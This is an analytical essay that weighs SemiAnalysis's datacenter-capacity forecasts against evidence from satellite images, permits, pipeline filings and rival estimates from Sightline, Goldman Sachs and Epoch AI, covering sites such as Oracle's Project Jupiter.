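The case of Core Scientific, which was preparing datacenters for the neocloud CoreWeave, has clearer outside confirmation. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, Core Scientific first told investors it would begin deliveries by mid-2025. It later promised 250 MW by the end of 2025, across several sites including one in Denton, Texas. In its mid-2025 quarterly filing, the company blamed weather and construction problems for further delays.

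A satellite image from October 29, 2025 showed several Denton buildings with no chillers. SemiAnalysis concluded that Core Scientific would miss the year-end target and told its clients to expect delays at CoreWeave. That conclusion seems safe because only two months were left, and in New Jersey workers were still installing the second set of chillers more than two months after the first went onto the roof.

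On November 10, CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion and blamed delays at an outside developer's datacenter. Companies don't like to admit such things, so this strongly confirms that there was a delay, but not how many megawatts were missing. If the October 29 image prompted SemiAnalysis's warning, clients had at most 12 days' notice. They already knew from Core Scientific's filings that the work was behind, but SemiAnalysis warned them that the latest deadline would slip too.

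Knuhtsen and colleagues also claim success for a forecast that was not about a delay. SemiAnalysis predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, which matches CoreWeave's own guidance. Investors would find it useful that SemiAnalysis can work out what CoreWeave's managers expect, but the managers can be wrong, as they were in 2025. The forecast will be confirmed only if CoreWeave reports 1.7 GW of active power after the year ends.

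### Oracle's campus in New Mexico

The developers STACK and BorderPlex are building Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, for Oracle, which will run it for OpenAI. The campus is supposed to generate its own electricity from gas, so its opening date depends on air permits and a pipeline as much as on the buildings.

The original plan had two gas-turbine plants, East and West, and the applicant filed for a separate air permit for each in November 2025. A plant of this kind that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year has to go through a much longer review. Running at full capacity all year, East could emit 521 tons of nitrogen oxides and West 388. The applicant offered to cap them at 248.90 and 249.97 tons. State regulators replied that they could not enforce limits so close to the threshold. To meet its cap, East would have had to emit less than half of its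 potential total, although the campus needs power day and night.

The applicant lowered both caps to 245 tons, but the proposal still drew more than 7,000 public comments. In late March the state ordered a hearing and postponed its decision from April 22 to July 21, as News From The States also reported. That month, SemiAnalysis warned its clients of a delay. On April 27, Oracle (2026) announced it would replace the turbines with up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. The change cut expected emissions to about 37 tons.

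The fuel cells still needed gas, and the pipeline to supply it had problems too. Transwestern, the pipeline company, was contracted to have it working by August 15, 2026. In March the state land office refused to let it cross state land. In April, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which has to approve the pipeline, objected that the application was incomplete. Cleanview's separate account of the project describes the same refusal and objection. Transwestern failed to fix the application in time, and in May FERC began a full review. SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for first power from 2027 to 2029. On its June 10 earnings call, Oracle still promised delivery in the first half of 2027.

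SemiAnalysis was right that the pipeline would be late. The land commissioner refused the route again in July, and in August Transwestern told FERC that the new date was February 1, 2027 (The Next Web, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*, 2026). Between those two events, Oracle said the project was on schedule (Oladimeji, *New Mexico Rejects Gas Pipeline for Oracle's 2.5GW Project Jupiter Data Center*, 2026).

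The 2029 date has held up less well. The best evidence against it is SemiAnalysis's own September forecast, in which Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028. On that schedule, first power would come as late as 2029 only if the fuel cells stood idle for well over a year after the gas arrived. FERC's speed probably explains the change. According to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), SemiAnalysis said in July that a full review would take 18 to 24 months, which would mean no approval before November 2027. By September FERC was moving unusually fast, though Holbrook and colleagues still doubted the February date because FERC had never approved a comparable pipeline that quickly.

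If gas arrives in April or May, Oracle would have only weeks to deliver anything in the first half of 2027. It might deliver a small part of the campus using gas brought in by truck. *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reported that Oracle was considering this option in October. SemiAnalysis has estimated that trucks could support at most 200 MW, and that every 100 MW would require about 55 tankers a day. Oracle could then say it had delivered on time even though more than 90% of the planned power was still missing.

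The air permit is also unresolved. Salas (2026) reported in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* that New Mexico's Supreme Court paused the permit process in August and let it resume in September. In mid-October the developers had not begun to build the on-site power plant because they were waiting for the permit. Gentin (2026) reported on November 5 in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that the developers had joined the state in asking to postpone the hearing, the first time they had wanted a delay. By then some buildings were up but had no power.

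## Disputes over total capacity, and what outsiders can check

Outsiders can use a satellite image to settle a dispute about one building, but a forecast for a whole year depends on which buildings a firm counts. In February 2026 Sightline Climate, which sells data on energy projects, predicted that 30–50% of the datacenter capacity planned for that year would be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported this as a share of projects rather than capacity. After Bloomberg used the data in April, some outlets went further and reported that half of the datacenters were delayed or cancelled. In June SemiAnalysis replied that its own forecast for 2026 had barely changed.

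### What Sightline counted

Sightline Climate (2026) tracked 777 datacenter projects larger than 50 MW that developers had announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 GW, were due to open worldwide in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction. The other 11 GW was still at the announcement stage, and a large datacenter usually takes 12 to 18 months to build.

Taken literally, these figures imply a worse year than Sightline predicted, because 11 of 16 GW is 69%. Sightline's 30–50% is instead a fairly loose extrapolation from the previous year's delays. Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, reported that 26% of the capacity due in 2025 had slipped and that another 10% of projects had pushed back their dates, and on that basis thought 30–50% fairly likely for 2026.

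Sightline's forecast also implied that the industry would build more in 2026 than in 2025, even if half of the 16 GW slipped. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* put the 16 GW at nearly three times what the industry had built in 2025. Wang told the outlet that Sightline had found only nine cancelled projects.

Knuhtsen and colleagues objected mainly to Sightline's list of projects. They said the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves in the United States. The list would also miss sites announced before 2024 and sites smaller than 50 MW. SemiAnalysis tries to track every site and puts speculative projects in 2028 or later.

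The difference is easy to see with Data City, a 5 GW campus whose developer promised 300 MW in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no news since the announcement and no sign of building in satellite images. In a count based on announcements, that is 300 MW of late capacity. In SemiAnalysis's model it was never 2026 capacity, so there is nothing to revise. Both firms could be right about the site and still publish very different delay rates. (SemiAnalysis does not show that Sightline counted Data City.)

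SemiAnalysis also thinks the projects most likely to be delayed belong to inexperienced developers. Wang agreed that delays were worse among newer companies, but gave QTS as a counterexample. QTS is an established developer that publishes the status of its projects, and it had announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024. About a quarter of that capacity was promised by the end of 2025 but was still under construction after that date.

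Sightline does not seem to have answered the rebuttal. Five weeks after the rebuttal, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same numbers, including the count of 777 projects, but attributed them to a firm called Currence, which may be Sightline under a new name.

### A stable forecast and an accurate one

SemiAnalysis's main evidence that it was right is that its forecasts for the end of 2026 hardly changed in six months. The forecast for North American self-build changed by about 1%, and the one for colocation by less than 5%. This supports only the narrower claim that the forecasts didn't include projects that were later cancelled, since those cancellations should have lowered them.

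Small revisions to a forecast don't show that it was accurate. If a firm predicts 20 GW in December and 19.8 GW in June, and 15 GW opens, the forecast changed by only 1% but was about a third too high both times. A total can also stay steady because a delay at one site cancels out an early opening at another, or because the analysts are slow to react to bad news. Accuracy is tested by comparing the capacity that opens during a year with a forecast made before the year began.

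Only partial figures for 2026 are available so far. Goldman Sachs estimated that 2.2 GW opened in the United States in the first quarter and forecast another 11.5 GW for the rest of the year. In June, *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) forecast 21 GW for the whole year.

| Source | Capacity in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | 16 GW planned, of which 30–50% late | Projects above 50 MW announced since 2024, worldwide |
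| Goldman Sachs | 13.7 GW added | United States, after an allowance for delays |
| SemiAnalysis | 21 GW added | United States, from its building-by-building model |

To reach 21 GW after opening 2.2 GW in the first quarter, the industry would have to open about 6.3 GW in each remaining quarter, almost three times the first-quarter figure. Goldman Sachs also expects a sharp acceleration, but to 3.8 GW a quarter. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of capacity, since SemiAnalysis gave its figure in an article about grid demand, where it would make sense to include cooling. If cooling and losses add 25% to IT power, 21 GW from the grid is about 17 GW of critical IT power.

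Goldman Sachs also expects only about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year to arrive on time. That is within Sightline's range, so Sightline's delay rate looks like a reasonable adjustment to developers' promised schedules. If SemiAnalysis is right about the sites under construction, Sightline's mistake was listing too few of them.

### 25 GW or 50 GW in 2027

*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) describes the next dispute, which was over SemiAnalysis's forecast of 43 GW worldwide for 2027. In October 2026 Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter, said on the All-In podcast that the forecast was too aggressive and that he had a "hunch" the figure would be about 25 GW. The article raised the forecast to more than 50 GW.

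SemiAnalysis answered with satellite pictures of 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction, with more than 24 GW due in 2027. Most were over half finished and already had their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. If those campuses open on time, they alone will account for nearly all of Gerstner's 25 GW for the whole world. SemiAnalysis says it tracks several hundred other advanced sites, so his number is probably too low.

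The 50 GW figure could still be wrong. SemiAnalysis counts 60 GW under construction, so either five-sixths of that would have to open in 2027, or builders would have to finish some capacity they hadn't started by October. Fast designs such as Meta's tents make the second possible. Cutting the 50 GW by another 40% to reflect Goldman Sachs' delay rate would be a mistake, because that rate applies to developers' schedules and SemiAnalysis says it has already adjusted for delays. Outsiders can't see how large that adjustment is.

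Signed leases are the other main support for the forecast. The article's subtitle gives a total of $1.3 trillion for the year to date, while the text gives slightly under $1 trillion in binding leases. The smaller figure may be a subset of the larger one. Either would be evidence that tenants want the space, but leases don't ensure that transformers will arrive on time.

### The forecast from March 2024

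One of SemiAnalysis's older forecasts of total capacity is nearly due. In March 2024, Patel and colleagues predicted that datacenters worldwide would need 96 GW of critical IT power by 2026, up from 49 GW in 2023, with AI taking about 40 GW. They based this on expected chip shipments, not a count of buildings, and warned that construction might not keep up.

SemiAnalysis was arguing against much lower figures, such as the International Energy Agency's forecast that AI datacenters would use 90 terawatt-hours in 2026, or about 10 GW running all year. That forecast now looks far too low, since Goldman Sachs expects the United States alone to add 13.7 GW of datacenters this year, much of it presumably for AI.

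It is harder to say whether 96 GW was right. In October 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues described 50 GW as essentially the whole world's datacenter capacity up to 2024. The industry would have to add another 46 GW in 2025 and 2026 to reach 96 GW. SemiAnalysis's forecast has the United States adding up to 21 GW in 2026, which leaves at least 25 GW for American construction in 2025 and for all other countries in both years. Goldman Sachs' numbers leave about 32 GW. A remainder of 25 GW is plausible, while 32 GW is a stretch but not absurd.

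The 2024 forecast seems to have been roughly right about the scale, and much better than the agency's. But most of this test compares SemiAnalysis with its own later figures, and the two aren't fully consistent. If capacity was already 49 GW in 2023 and only about 50 GW at the end of 2024, it hardly grew in a year when hyperscalers were building quickly, so one of the numbers must be imprecise.

### Microsoft's chips

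Ed Zitron, a writer who thinks AI is a financial bubble, argues that companies are running far fewer AI chips than their announcements imply. In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, Zitron (2026) described data from a source familiar with Microsoft's GPU capacity, which showed about 2.2 million chips, mostly H100s and H200s, using 1.993 GW. He could not establish whether OpenAI had a separate allocation that the data left out. He also quoted a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had about 12 GW of capacity, only about 2 GW of it centred on AI chips.

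The leaked figure of 1.993 GW probably covers only the chips and leaves out their supporting equipment. It works out to 906 watts per chip, well below the 1,389 watts that SemiAnalysis allows for an H100 and its share of other equipment. An H100 alone is rated at 700 watts and a typical Blackwell at about 1,200, so a mix of 60% Hoppers and 40% Blackwells would average 900. With supporting equipment, 2.2 million chips in that mix would need about 3.4 GW, still well under a third of Microsoft's 12 GW.

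None of this contradicts a figure SemiAnalysis has published. SemiAnalysis has described unprecedented growth in the capacity Microsoft built for itself in 2024 and 2025, but that capacity can also power ordinary cloud servers, of which Microsoft has many. The leak does show that converting a company's total power into GPUs can greatly overstate the count. At 1.8 kilowatts each, 12 GW would support 6.7 million Blackwells, three times the number of chips in the leak.

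Zitron's broader claim, that most of the GPUs are sitting in storage, would matter more to SemiAnalysis, whose fleet estimates rest on shipments. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that the company had chips it couldn't plug in. A shortage of finished buildings would explain that, and there seems to be one. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reported that only 1.4% of the 10.9 GW in the main markets was vacant in the first half of 2026. But the leak covers only GPUs in operation, so it can't show that most are in storage. A SemiAnalysis client could compare the 2.2 million with the firm's estimate for Microsoft, but that estimate isn't public.

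Zitron had also looked for the buildings behind Nadella's statement that Microsoft had added about a gigawatt in each of two successive quarters. In May, in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he went through the company's announced sites and found about 342 MW, at two campuses in Wisconsin and Georgia. His search would miss most of what Microsoft leases from developers or rents from neoclouds, as he partly conceded. He also estimated the Georgia campus's capacity from its backup generators, which is risky for AI datacenters because many of Meta's have none, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

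Some of the disagreement is about what counts as finished. SemiAnalysis cites Crusoe's campus in Abilene, Texas, and Amazon's in Indiana as proof that giant sites get built, but Zitron cites both to argue the opposite. By his account, Abilene had two working buildings of about 103 MW each in May, out of a planned 1.2 GW, and seven of Amazon's 30 buildings were operating in October 2025. Large campuses open one building at a time, so a count of working megawatts is more useful than calling a site built or not built.

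### Paying to see the evidence

These disputes are hard to settle because the lists of sites are available only to paying customers. Sightline also shares its project-level data only with clients. SemiAnalysis goes further and withholds part of its method, writing in its rebuttal that "the full stack is not disclosed publicly". Outsiders cannot rerun its model or check which 2026 sites it includes.

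The firm also chooses which of its predictions to discuss. Knuhtsen and colleagues list delays they caught at sites for Oracle, Nebius and CoreWeave, and two correct predictions of company figures. They add that they have flagged many other delays, some of which have happened and many of which haven't yet. They don't say how many warnings turned out to be wrong. A firm that reviews thousands of sites dozens of times a year could fill an article with successes whether it was right 90% of the time or 40%. SemiAnalysis accused Sightline of using a bad denominator, but its own record leaves out the total number of predictions, so outsiders can't calculate how often it was right.

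There are reasonable answers to this. Clients can question the analysts and see the site-by-site figures. Much of the underlying evidence is public. In the New Mexico case, anyone could look up the permit applications by number and follow the pipeline dispute in federal filings. Clients also have money at stake, and could stop paying if they found a large error in the figures for their own companies.

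That last check works best for big companies that buy the data. Microsoft can judge the estimate for Microsoft, but probably knows little more than SemiAnalysis about Amazon. Luk objected that the table of DeepSeek's chips was behind a paywall, but probably no customer knew how many GPUs DeepSeek had. Clients who find mistakes also have no reason to publish them.

### Epoch AI's open estimates

Epoch AI, a research group, does similar work and publishes its assumptions. To count chips, it mostly divides a company's revenue from them by an estimated price. For example, if a seller earned $35 billion from an accelerator in one quarter and the price was between $30,000 and $40,000, it sold between 875,000 and 1.17 million. Epoch AI gives a range with its estimates, and a reader who thinks the price is wrong can change it and recalculate the count.

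The revenue method also has weaknesses. Big customers negotiate private discounts, and Google keeps most of its TPUs, so there is no ordinary sale price to divide by. But its errors differ from those in a count of wafers and memory. A wrong guess about yield would throw off SemiAnalysis's supply estimate but not Epoch AI's revenue calculation, which makes agreement between the two more convincing. They agree fairly well on TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers and on the memory shortage. Their estimates of whole company fleets are harder to compare because SemiAnalysis sells its fleet estimates.

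Epoch AI estimates datacenter power from the cooling equipment in satellite images, much as SemiAnalysis does with chillers, but it covers far fewer sites. It publishes permits and notes on each one.

Openness makes mistakes easier to attack. Zitron called Epoch AI "uniquely terrible" at calculating capacity because it gave 425 MW for xAI's Colossus 1, which he puts at around 300 MW. The two figures may cover different things. By SemiAnalysis's arithmetic, the site's roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s would need about 278 MW, or 347 MW with cooling and losses, and about 35,000 Blackwells would bring the total to 425 MW. Zitron doesn't know how many Blackwells are there. Yet he used a permit that Epoch AI had found to argue for a lower figure for Microsoft's Wisconsin campus than others had given. Outsiders can't dispute figures in a paid spreadsheet in this way.

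### Commercial ties

SemiAnalysis sells its research to companies it covers. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, all the world's largest technology companies use the Datacenter Model for investment decisions, as do large energy and industrial firms and the biggest investors on Wall Street. SemiAnalysis also buys from at least one company it covers, having spent more than $170,000 in one week on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its public articles also advertise its paid models. The rebuttal of Sightline, for example, referred readers worried about delays to the Datacenter Model.

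These ties give SemiAnalysis mixed incentives. Equipment suppliers would like to hear that construction is speeding up, while an investor betting against CoreWeave would pay for early news of a delay. SemiAnalysis also gains attention from a bold forecast and loses some credibility if the forecast is wrong.

There is no evidence that a customer has got SemiAnalysis to change a number, and there is some evidence against simple favouritism. In 2024 SemiAnalysis wrote that Amazon was lagging in AI datacenters and that Meta's old design had the lowest power density of any hyperscaler's. In June 2026 it publicly contradicted the delivery date for New Mexico that Oracle had given investors eight days earlier.
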